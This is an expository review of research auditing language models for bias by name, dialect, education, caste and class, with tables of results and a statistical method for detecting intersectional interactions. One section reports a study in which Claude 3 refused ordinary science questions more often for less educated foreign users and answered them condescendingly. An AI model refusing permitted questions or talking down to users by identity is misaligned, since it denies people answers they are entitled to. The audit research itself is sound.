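Gao and colleagues ran the broadest recent audit, testing fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They matched fictitious applicants to about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the US and asked each model whether the applicant should get a phone interview, "yes" or "no". The race test had 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name, and the gender test had twice as many. The table shows seven of the models.

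| Model | Released | Share passed in race test | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
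| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

The 2023 model favoured white names and men. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names, and none of the twelve also tested for gender bias significantly favoured men. Most of the gaps are small, but Claude 3 Haiku passed about 22% of men and 28% of women, a statistically significant difference. This gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79, just below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule.

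GPT-5.4 mini looks fair on both race and gender, and perhaps it is. But swapping white and Black names changed its decision in about 7% of pairs, almost equally often in each direction. Some of this may be random variation, although Gao and colleagues used settings that should make answers repeatable. The totals would look the same if the model favoured Black women over white women and white men over Black men. Gao and colleagues scored all four groups, so they have the data to distinguish these explanations, but they published results only for race and gender separately. The published results of the largest audit of recent models therefore can't be used to determine whether there is intersectional bias.

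### Why the audits disagree

One explanation is that developers have changed how they train models. A language model first learns to predict text, including text that reflects old prejudices. In a second stage, called post-training, the developer uses examples and human feedback to make it more helpful and less offensive. Gaebler and colleagues suggest in the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025) that post-training meant to correct biases caused the preference for women and minorities. The switch after 2023 in Gao and colleagues' results fits this explanation, as does the contrast with Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models. Developers built those from a model trained only to predict text, then adapted them mainly for search. But the evidence is indirect. None of these studies tested the same model before and after post-training, and Gao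 and colleagues had only one model from 2023.

Changes in training also can't explain why audits of the same model disagree. GPT-3.5 appears in four of the audits, including *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five older models what salary the person should earn.

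| Audit | What GPT-3.5 had to produce | Result for gender | Result for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a phone interview | Men ahead | White names ahead |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Women ahead | Black women highest, Black men lowest |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 for a teaching job | Women ahead | Black, Hispanic and Asian names ahead |
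| Keita and colleagues | Annual salary | Men ahead | Less consistent across models than gender |

The audits may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the task probably matters more. GPT-4o mini passed women more often than men in Gao and colleagues' test, yet Keita and colleagues found that it suggested an average of $899 more a year for the male version of a résumé when told to act as an ordinary recruiter. An employer who used one model for both shortlisting and setting pay could plausibly see opposite biases at the two steps. The ranking of groups can also change outside hiring. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked models including GPT-4 for advice about a named person, for instance in negotiating the price of a car. Names associated with Black women received the worst outcomes, although Black women were the highest-scoring group in An and colleagues'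 audit.

Results can also vary with the prompt, although changing it made little difference in Gaebler and colleagues' study. They reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia and told GPT-3.5 to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, and the pattern held each time. Context may matter more. Karvonen and Marks (2025), cited by Keita and colleagues, found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once they added realistic details to the prompt. The resulting gaps in interview rates, of up to 12 percentage points, favoured Black and female candidates. Gao and colleagues' own figures are another reason for caution, because GPT-oss-120b passed 13% of applicants in their race test and 45% in their gender test with the same instructions. They don't explain this difference, which is far larger than any gap between groups.

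Finally, a name can also hint at class, age, religion or where someone's parents came from, so a gap between two sets of names reflects these signals as well as race and gender. One remedy is to use many names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight race and gender groups, and gives the men and women of each racial group the same surnames.

Audits can also vary the signals separately. In Keita and colleagues' main test, all five models gave the male version a higher average salary in all six racial groups, by 1% to 2.8% depending on the model and the recruiter it played. But the two versions also differed in their descriptions, so that a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". On a sample of 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues swapped the descriptions while keeping the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect,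 they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. The main test alone could easily have led readers to attribute the whole gap to the name, title and pronouns.

### Equal scores from a model that can't judge

A program that gave every applicant 90 out of 100 would pass any counterfactual audit, even though it couldn't tell strong candidates from weak ones. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) looked for less extreme versions of this problem in free chatbots that a manager might use. He tested thirteen models on eight platforms in 2025, using three fictitious résumés: a strong candidate for finance director, a reasonable one for human resources (HR) manager, and a weak one for a senior post in fraud prevention. He submitted each résumé under Black, Hispanic and white names of both genders, and also with the name redacted.

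The direction of the biases varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the weak résumé lower with every group's names than with no name, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored the strong résumé higher with every group's names. On the HR résumé, Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered its score only for Black men's names, and Mistral's Medium 3 lowered its score for white men's names by a very large amount relative to the spread of its scores. With only three first names for each combination of race and gender, any single result is weak evidence about a whole group.

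Grok 3 seemed close to unbiased, so Webster checked whether it could tell a suitable applicant from an unsuitable one. For the HR job, it gave 92 to the HR résumé, 92 to the fraud candidate's résumé and 89 to the finance candidate's. GPT-4o gave the same résumés 83, 61 and 24. Webster then wrote two résumés for a waiter and barista applying to be finance director, one of them full of nonsensical financial jargon. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both very low scores. Grok 3's ratings depended almost entirely on whether the résumé contained the jargon.

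Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". Grok 3 may have had some ability to judge résumés, since its ratings differed when each of the three candidates applied for the job that matched their background. But it failed to connect candidates' experience to the job, which is most of what screening is for. A model can also recognize irrelevant jargon and still be biased, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it gave lower scores to résumés with names. An audit that finds equal scores should include some plainly unsuitable applicants to test whether the model can judge suitability. Wilson and Caliskan's check that résumés matched their own occupations served this purpose, but many audits lack one.

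### From the model to the employer

These audits show that a name can change a model's output, but each result applies to one model, one prompt and one set of names. None of the audits tested a system that an employer was using.

An employer's software may combine a language model with keyword filters, a minimum score and a recruiter who can overrule it, and any of these could reduce or increase the model's bias. Wilson and Caliskan note that most hiring systems are proprietary, so independent researchers can't get the access needed to test them. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, one of the largest suppliers, must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Their results can't show whether those claims are true. Testing the claims would require records of real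 applicants, like those researchers have obtained for the hiring tool pymetrics.

A test that changed only names would find no bias in a program that deleted every name before reading a résumé, but the program could still mark people down for other things that go with race or gender. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious clues from the Texas applications, and the differences in selection rates between groups of real applicants hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text, perhaps from the jobs people had held or the dialect of English they spoke.

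## Audits of language models by dialect, language and class

Dialect can indicate race and class, unusual grammar can indicate that someone learned English late, and users often tell chatbots about their schooling or home town. Counterfactual audits can vary these signals as they vary names, but less cleanly, because changing dialect or background tends to alter several at once.

### The same message in two dialects

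Linguists study prejudice against dialects by playing listeners recordings in two dialects and asking what the speakers are like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this "matched guise" method to language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, each with a translation into Standardized American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", translated as "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy". A second test used unmatched tweets typical of Black and of white users, which gave less control but was closer to what people really post.

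The twelve models ranged from versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-2 and two other early models linked African American English most strongly with adjectives that included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which Americans had also chosen to describe African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models' top adjectives were all positive.

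The prejudice also affected decisions. The models linked African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and Standardized American English with psychologist, professor and economist. Hofmann and colleagues then gave the models hypothetical criminal trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for Standardized American English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standardized American English. No court decides cases this way, so the percentages are a poor guide to real trials. But the gaps are good evidence of prejudice, since the matched and unmatched texts gave similar results.

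Training with human feedback reduced the models' overt prejudice against African Americans but not their covert prejudice against speakers of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of the dialect it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that was not statistically significant. The gap between overt and covert prejudice therefore widened because overt prejudice fell. The comparison covers only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways, but it helps explain how a model can favour Black names, as several did in the résumé audits, and still associate unfavourable adjectives with the way many Black people write.

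The audit compared people on one characteristic, but it is unclear whether that characteristic was race or class. In an earlier experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners judged a Black speaker more working-class and less educated when the speaker used African American English. A model's reaction to the dialect could therefore be partly a reaction to class. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English, another stigmatized dialect, and concluded that a general dislike of dialects could not adequately explain their results. That makes race an important part of the explanation, but it does not separate race from class. The audit also did not report whether the models treated women who used African American English differently from men who did.

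### Later tests of dialect

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the people who wrote matched tweets on a numerical scale, either one at a time or in pairs, and found greater bias in pairs. Most of the résumé audits in the previous section scored each application separately, so they could understate the bias of a hiring program that compares applicants directly, at least if the program reads anything they wrote in their own dialect.

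*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews evidence on where the prejudice comes from. Developers filter web text for quality and toxicity before training, and the filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. The dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. The problem continues in human-feedback training, which often uses a reward model, a program trained on people's ratings to score the language model's answers. Reward models were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often scored the version in standard English higher. This could be one reason human feedback did so little to reduce covert prejudice in GPT-3.5.

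Dialect can also cause problems when a model isn't being asked to judge the writer. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines models that change the dialect into standard English without telling the user, and tests whether adjusting the models' internal activity makes this less common.

### Users with less schooling or less English

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B give worse answers to some users. They put a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. They took 1,000 school science questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

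On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no user biography. The results on SciQ were weaker and varied by model. Accuracy fell most for less educated non-native speakers.

But the biographies in this first experiment differed in far more than schooling and English. The educated native speaker was a world-famous neuroscientist from Boston, while the less educated non-native speaker was Alexei, a villager who likes fishing and says "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore wrote further pairs of biographies for users from the US and Iran, changing only the level of education within each pair. The table shows the share of questions that Claude answered correctly.

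| User in the biography | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| No biography | 78.2% | 95.6% |
| More educated, US | 76.5% | 94.1% |
| More educated, Iran | 77.4% | 94.8% |
| Less educated, US | 74.1% | 91.7% |
| Less educated, Iran | 66.2% | 69.3% |

An auditor who varied education only for Americans, and country only for educated people, would have found very little difference. From those two comparisons, the auditor would have predicted 92.4% accuracy on SciQ for the less educated Iranian user, 23 points above the actual figure.

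Refusals were also most common for less educated foreigners. Across the experiments, Claude declined to answer 10.9% of their questions, compared with 3.8% for educated foreigners, 3.3% for educated Americans and 3.0% for less educated Americans. It avoided subjects such as nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and the September 11 attacks with less educated users from Iran or Russia, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users. It told a Russian villager that it couldn't discuss which bombs release most of their energy as heat. Refusals count as failures in the accuracy figures, so they explain part of the drop in accuracy.

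The researchers also found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for educated users and for the other two models. They reported this by education only, so the effect of foreign origin is unclear. Some of Claude's replies read as if it were playing the user. Asked about investing, it wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." If Claude treated the biography as a role to play, some of its wrong answers may have imitated what such a user would say. This would serve users just as badly, but developers would need a different fix than if the model were deliberately withholding answers.

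The results are harder to generalise because other models behaved differently. GPT-4 showed no significant differences on the matched biographies. Llama's accuracy on SciQ fell from 88.7% to 67.4% for the educated American, lower than the 74.3% for the less educated one, so something other than status affected its accuracy. The size of the effect also depended on the wording for Claude. With another set of biographies, it answered about 80% of science questions correctly for less educated Iranians, compared with 69.3% with the matched set, but 92% for less educated Americans.

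In February 2026, MIT News' announcement, *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*, called the three models "leading AI models", but all three had been out for almost two years or longer, so the figures may not hold for current chatbots. However, the situation the audit imitated has become more common, because chatbots can now remember personal details from earlier conversations.

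### Explanations for Indian and American students

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) examined how somewhat newer models explain science, rather than whether they answer correctly. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from 2025. The study used profiles of 100 invented Indian students and 100 invented American students. Each Indian profile listed caste, income, type of college, location, school board, gender, disability, and whether the student was taught in English or in a regional language such as Hindi. The American profiles listed race instead of caste, and type of school (public, private or charter) instead of school board. They left out language because all the American students had studied in English.

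In one task, the model chose the most suitable of five explanations at different levels of difficulty. In the other, it wrote its own explanation of a problem from a mathematics benchmark or from JEEBench, a collection of questions from India's engineering entrance exam. The researchers measured how difficult the writing was with three readability formulas, which use features such as word and sentence length to estimate the American school grade a reader would need to understand the text.

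Income had the most consistent effect. All four models gave richer students more complex explanations in both countries. Students at prestigious colleges, meaning the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) and the Ivy League, also received more complex explanations than students at state or community colleges. Students with disabilities usually received simpler ones, except from GPT-OSS, which did the opposite for Indian students. Some of the gaps on JEEBench appear below, and the first three are from GPT-4o mini.

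| Students compared | Country | Gap in grade levels |
|---|---|---|
| High and low income | India | 0.43 |
| High and low income | US | 0.61 |
| Without and with a disability | US | 0.76 |
| High-income, privileged caste and lower-income, disadvantaged caste, all at IITs | India | about 0.9 |

When Gupta and colleagues combined type of college with income, the gap between rich IIT students and poor students at state colleges was 1.15 grade levels. The gap between the most and least privileged profiles was 2.55. They call the effect non-additive, but the gap would also grow if the penalties added up.

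Three of the four models gave simpler explanations to students schooled in Hindi or a regional language. On the mathematics problems, the most difficult tenth of explanations all went to students from English-medium schools, who made up 63 of the 100 Indian profiles. Gupta and colleagues call language the largest single effect in India, but their figures don't really support this, since the language gaps were between 0.14 and 0.26 standard deviations and the income gaps were as large as 0.81. They also report that, within the IITs, students from regional-language schools got explanations about 2.6 grade levels simpler. That is more than the 2.55-level gap between the most and least privileged profiles, so it probably comes from comparing a few extreme cases.

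Caste and race had little effect by themselves. Most differences were not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and GPT-4o mini treated General-category students and students from the Scheduled Castes (the official term for groups once called untouchable) almost identically on JEEBench. Among the exceptions, GPT-4o gave simpler explanations to partly Hispanic students than to white students. The disability penalty did not consistently increase with caste disadvantage. It was 1.06 grade levels for students from the Scheduled Tribes (India's officially recognised Indigenous groups), 0.74 for General-category students and 0.54 for students from the Scheduled Castes.

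Caste and race could still matter indirectly. In India, caste is related to family income and access to English-medium schools, and low income and schooling in another language both lowered the level of the explanations. In the US, students at historically Black colleges received simpler explanations than Ivy League students. The gap was similar for community college students, so the models may have been responding to the college's prestige, but many Black students would be affected either way.

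A simpler explanation might help a student who struggles with English, and Gupta and colleagues don't claim to know which level teaches best. Readability is also a poor measure of quality. In one example, Qwen explained the same electrical circuit to a rich IIT student at grade level 18.7 and to a poor, disabled student from a Scheduled Tribe at 8.4. Both explanations wrongly subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get the voltage across the capacitor. Voltages don't combine that way in an alternating-current circuit, and the correct value is about 173 volts. The more serious difference was that the simpler explanation used so much of its length on basic definitions that it hit the length limit before reaching the advanced steps.

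A bigger weakness is that the prompt told the model to suit the explanation to the student's "background and learning level" but gave no marks or past work, so a model that followed the instruction could use only the student's identity. The results therefore show what the models assume without other evidence. A tutoring program would often have a record of the student's answers, and an audit that included such a record could test whether the models still rely on income and schooling when they have better evidence.

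### Questions that combine race and class

Other auditors ask models directly about people of different races and classes. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested six models on two parts of the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a public set of multiple-choice questions. One part combines race with socioeconomic status and the other race with gender. A typical question describes two people and asks who stole merchandise, or who is wealthy.

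Half of the design consists of ambiguous questions, whose text doesn't contain enough information to answer them. The correct answer is then "unknown", and the models usually chose it, which left Boufaied and colleagues with very little data for judging fairness between subgroups. If a model answers "unknown" to 990 of 1,000 ambiguous questions and the other ten answers are spread over a dozen combinations of race and class, most combinations have one answer or none, and a single different guess could reverse their ranking. A low bias score then mainly reflects how rarely the model guesses. It is weak evidence about how the model would treat people in a task with no "unknown" option, such as choosing the difficulty of an explanation.

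The other questions contain enough information to identify the right person, so every subgroup produces usable answers. On race and class, the models were more accurate when the right answer matched a stereotype than when it contradicted one. On race and gender, five of the six models showed the opposite pattern. Perhaps developers have worked harder on the prejudices that people test for most often, although the audit can't show this. A good result on race and gender doesn't guarantee a good result on race and class, and many of the best-known audits cover only race and gender.

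Boufaied and colleagues also asked the six models the same questions repeatedly and found that the answers varied from run to run, more for some models than others. None of the six was consistently both fair and reliable.

### Combinations in recorded harms

Auditors can test only the combinations of identities they think of. Records of actual harm can reveal others. *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) analysed 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harms involving AI. A language model with a fixed set of criteria read the reports and identified 1,513 harmed subjects and their identities, with 98% accuracy.

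Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. Harm was up to three times as high for adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites. According to Bogucka and colleagues, risk assessments usually consider one characteristic at a time, and those that combine characteristics look almost exclusively at race and gender. They would therefore miss all three groups, which are defined partly by age, class or politics.

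Such results depend heavily on which incidents researchers count. *AI for All* (2024) examined 551 incidents from the same database and classed 189 as related to diversity and inclusion. Race was the most common characteristic among these, followed by gender, which came up in 60 incidents. A researcher looking for discrimination might reasonably leave out a fake nude image of a schoolgirl, even though it harms her because of her age and sex.

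The database also contains only what somebody noticed and reported. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that statistics from it do not represent all harms from AI, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes underreporting as systemic, so a count is a lower limit for most kinds of harm. News coverage distorts the statistics further. The AI Incident Database's *Adolescent girls* page includes an October 2023 case in which someone made and shared fake nude images of students at Westfield High School in New Jersey. That incident has 57 reports, so a count of reports would give it 57 times the weight of an incident that a single local newspaper covered.

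Political elites probably appear among the worst-affected groups partly because journalists write about fake videos of senators but seldom about fake videos of shop assistants. The records also don't include how many people in each group encountered AI systems without being harmed, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them. They are better evidence for which combinations of characteristics to test than for how much the risk differs between them.

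Class and language are especially likely to be missing, because victims have a hard time seeing the harms found by the audits in this section. A fake image is obvious to the person in it, but a student who receives a simplified explanation has no reason to suspect that a richer classmate got a different one.

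## Testing whether two identities interact: an audit of 13 language models in India

The 2.55-grade gap that Gupta and colleagues found between the most and least privileged students could reflect an interaction or separate penalties adding up. To tell which, an auditor has to estimate the gap that the separate penalties would produce on their own and compare it with the observed gap. In *LLM GerryMandering*, published in November 2026, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues describe a method for this, test it on data where they know the right answer, and use it to audit language models with descriptions of invented people from India.

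### What two separate effects predict

Many audits call a result intersectional when people with a combination of identities fare worse than people with any one of those identities alone. Rahul and colleagues give an example of why this proves little. Suppose a model estimates how anxious and how depressed people are. Compared with a Hindu man, it rates a Hindu woman three points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man four points higher on depression. If the two effects just add up, it rates a Muslim woman three points higher on anxiety and four points higher on depression. Because the scales are separate, the two shifts are at right angles, and by Pythagoras's theorem her ratings are five points away from the Hindu man's. Five is more than either three or four, so the usual rule would count this as intersectional bias, even though her ratings only combine the effect of being a woman with the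 effect of being Muslim.

The rule can also miss a real interaction. Suppose being Muslim lowers the anxiety rating by four points instead, so that adding the effects puts a Muslim woman one point below the Hindu man. If the model rates her three points below him, the interaction is two points. But the rule does not detect it, because she is still closer to the Hindu man than a Muslim man is.

Two shifts of the same size add up to a larger shift than either one alone whenever the angle between them is less than 120 degrees. (For two shifts of length u at an angle θ, the squared length of their sum is 2u² + 2u² cos θ, which is more than u² as long as cos θ is above −½.) With many scales, most pairs of shifts are roughly perpendicular, so most combinations satisfy the rule even without an interaction. In artificial data with no interactions, 75.5% of subgroups satisfied it when Rahul and colleagues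 used nine personality and symptom scores, and 89.5% did when they used the answers to individual questions.

If a model makes a new error when another identity is added to a prompt, that isn't evidence that the identities interact. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, took test questions that mention one identity and inserted others, so that "female employee" might become "older female employee". They made 479,066 such items and counted the errors that appeared or disappeared in ten models. A model that does worse on the longer phrase may be biased against older people in general, in which case adding "older" to "male employee" would worsen its answers just as much. Ruling this out would also require the model's answers for "employee" and "older employee". The benchmark is useful for its stated purpose, which is to check whether a fairness result holds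 when someone adds another identity.

Rahul and colleagues instead define the interaction as whatever remains after subtracting the additive prediction:

interaction = subgroup's average − (overall average + shift for the first identity + shift for the second identity)

A shift is the average for everyone with that identity minus the overall average. The first section's table of invented selection rates used the same calculation, which is a fairly literal reading of Crenshaw's phrase about exceeding the sum of racism and sexism. The interaction has nine components, one for each score, and its size is the length of the vector they form.

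The researchers get the prediction from a linear regression, which finds the effects that best fit the whole dataset. Each value of each attribute, such as being Muslim or being rich, has its own effect, and there are no terms for combinations. The prediction for a person is the sum of the effects for that person's attributes. The difference between the prediction and the model's actual answer is called the residual, and a subgroup's interaction is its average residual. The regression includes all the attributes, even when the auditor is interested in only two. If the Muslim women in the data happened to be poorer than average, the effect of poverty would look like an interaction in a regression on religion and gender alone.

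### Allowing for chance in 738 comparisons

Chance alone will make a subgroup of 50 people differ somewhat from its prediction, so the auditor also needs to know how large a difference chance could produce. A common method is to shuffle the identity labels among the people in the dataset many times and count how often the shuffled data give a result as large as the real one. But shuffling removes the separate effects of gender and religion along with any interaction, so a result larger than the shuffled ones shows that identity matters in some way but not whether gender and religion interact.

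Rahul and colleagues used a method that keeps the separate effects. They kept each person's predicted score, randomly flipped the sign of the residual, and added the two together. A real interaction pushes the residuals of everyone in a subgroup in the same direction. After the flips, about half of those residuals point the other way, so the interaction cancels out, while the ordinary variation between people stays the same size. The researchers made 2,000 such datasets for each model and repeated the analysis on every one.

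The researchers tested 738 subgroups. At the usual 5% significance level, that many tests would produce about 37 false alarms even if there were no interactions. The researchers therefore recorded the most extreme subgroup in each of the 2,000 artificial datasets, after adjusting for the greater variation in small subgroups. They counted a real subgroup as showing an interaction only if it was more extreme than 95% of those extremes. This should keep the chance of even one false alarm in the whole search at about 5%.

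### A test on data with known answers

Nobody knows which interactions a real language model has, so Rahul and colleagues checked their method on artificial data. They rebuilt the answers of three models to keep every separate effect but remove all interactions, and counted the false alarms. Then they added interactions of known size and counted how many each method found.

| What the method compares the subgroup with | Data used to allow for chance | Datasets with any false alarm | False alarms per dataset | Planted interactions found |
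|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity alone | Labels shuffled | 100% | 66.1 | 48% |
| Each identity alone | Separate effects kept | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% |
| Additive prediction | Separate effects kept | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% |

The usual rule (first row) found almost half of the planted interactions, but only 6% of the subgroups it flagged had one. Keeping the separate effects (second row) removed nearly all the false alarms, and the rule then found 32% of the interactions. This repaired rule still measures how far a subgroup is from the average, so it misses interactions that change a subgroup's profile without moving it much farther away. When the planted interaction was fairly large and at right angles to the subgroup's expected shift, the repaired rule found 35% of cases and the additive method found 97%. When the interaction pointed in the same direction as the shift, the two did about equally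 well.

The test somewhat favored the new method, because the planted pattern was one the method had already found in real answers. The new method also improves much less on standard statistical tests for interaction than on the rule that many audits of language models use. A regression that tests each score separately for interactions, with error estimates that allow for uneven variation, found the same pattern in 76% of cases, with almost the same rate of false alarms as the new method. When the interaction affected only one question out of 82, the regression found 97% of cases and the new method 53%, although nearly half of the regression's flags were wrong.

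### Ten thousand invented Indians

For the audit, Rahul and colleagues wrote 10,000 personas, which are short descriptions of invented people. Each persona has a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, social class, religion and caste or community. They assigned these traits independently of one another, except that they chose a religion in which the persona's caste occurs. The descriptions put people in everyday scenes. In one, a young woman waits for a ferry, and the people around her mention that she is Kamma (a caste), lower middle class, Hindu and lesbian.

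The models then rated each persona on 82 statements from psychological questionnaires, such as "This person is the life of the party". The researchers combined the answers into nine scores, which cover five broad personality traits, enjoyment of thinking, concern for others, anxiety and depression. Thirteen of the models were open models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Phi and Qwen families. The researchers also tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but left it out of the averages.

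The additive method flagged an average of 22 of the 738 subgroups per model, or 3.0%. The usual rule flagged 52, or 7.1%, and only about nine subgroups were on both lists. Since the usual rule had produced 66 false alarms per dataset in artificial data with no interactions, its 52 flags are very weak evidence of interactions. The additive method's rate also depends on which data are analysed. It rose to 55 subgroups, or 7.5%, when the researchers analysed the separate answers instead of the nine scores.

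Gender identity combined with sexual orientation was the strongest pairing in every model on the nine scores. It made up 12 of the 738 subgroups but accounted for a third of all flags. All 13 open models showed an interaction for transgender people described as queer and for those described as heterosexual, and 12 showed one for queer men. These findings partly overlap, because one unusual subgroup distorts the predictions for others that share an identity with it. When the researchers added a term for queer transgender people to the regression, the result for queer men remained significant in only four of the 12 models.

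In the analysis of separate answers, class also interacted with other identities. Interactions appeared in all 13 models for poor working-class transgender people, and for heterosexual people who were either poor or ultra rich.

The models described queer transgender people as more outgoing, more agreeable and less anxious than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. The shifts were small. A typical model scored them 0.28 points below the prediction on an anxiety questionnaire that runs from 0 to 21. The direction also depended on the prompt's wording. Anxiety was below the prediction in 10 of 13 models with the original prompts, but in only five of 12 with one rewording and one of 12 with another. The audit therefore does not establish whether being both transgender and queer makes a model's prejudice better or worse. The evidence that the two labels interact in some way is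 much stronger. When the researchers retested five models on new personas, all the main results for this pairing reappeared, compared with only about half of all the flagged subgroups.

### A caste interaction that the main test missed

No subgroup involving caste had an interaction in more than four of the 13 models. This is surprising given how much caste affects life in India, but it was mostly due to a lack of data. The audit crosses 31 castes and communities with six social classes, which makes 186 combinations with about 54 personas each. The researchers dropped 47 combinations that had fewer than 50 personas, and the rest were barely large enough to test.

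They therefore ran a counterfactual audit of a few chosen combinations. They wrote four versions of a persona, one with the original two labels, one with only the first label changed, one with only the second changed, and one with both changed. If the labels don't interact, the effect of changing both equals the sum of the effects of changing each alone. For comparison, they included a pair of small changes that they didn't expect to interact.

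| Labels changed | Median size of interaction | Models in which it clearly exceeds the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle class to upper middle class (yardstick) | 0.47 | |

Brahmins are traditionally the priestly caste, and Dalits belong to the castes once called untouchable. Caste and class interacted about as strongly as gender identity and sexual orientation did. The models tended to describe a poor Dalit as more conscientious, less outgoing and less neurotic than you would expect from the two labels separately. An auditor who ran only the main test could easily have reported that caste doesn't interact with any other identity.

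### Rounding, and what the scores leave out

The models had to answer in whole numbers, and rounding can create an interaction where there wasn't one. Rahul and colleagues give the example of a model whose underlying score for a statement is 2.2 and which rounds scores above 2.5 up to 3. Two identities each add 0.2, whether or not the other is present. Either one alone brings the score to 2.4, which the model reports as 2, but together they bring it to 2.6, which it reports as 3, so the rounded scores show an interaction.

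In artificial data with rounded answers and no interactions built in, the additive method raised a false alarm in 20% of datasets instead of the intended 5%. The 20% excludes flags on subgroups where rounding itself created a detectable interaction. Counting those as false alarms too, as the researchers' preregistered plan implies, raises the figure to 40%. The alternatives they tried raised false alarms in 73% to 100% of datasets. A single flagged subgroup is therefore tentative evidence to check further, preferably with a statistical model designed for ordered answers.

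All the personas come from one country. The researchers included rare combinations of identities as often as common ones, so the results can't be used to estimate how often real Indians encounter these interactions. The open models are small by current standards, with no more than 24 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning, so leading models could behave differently.

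The audit measures which personality traits models attribute to people, not whether those attributions cause harm, which depends on how the models are used. A medical chatbot that underestimates a patient's anxiety could take the patient less seriously, while the same mistake in a hiring program might improve an applicant's chances.

### How small is too small

Rahul and colleagues could fix their shortage of Dalit personas by writing more. An auditor who works with records of real applicants or defendants can't create more records, and the smallest groups are often the ones the auditor is most worried about.

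Suppose a program selects 15 of 30 Black women, a selection rate of 50%. The usual margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30, or about 18 percentage points, so the program's underlying rate for Black women could plausibly be anything from 32% to 68%. If the most-selected group has a rate of 60%, and is large enough for that figure to be precise, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53, a severe failure of the four-fifths rule, to 1.13, which would mean that Black women do best. Halving the margin requires four times as many people, so a margin of nine points takes 120 Black women and a margin of five takes nearly 400.

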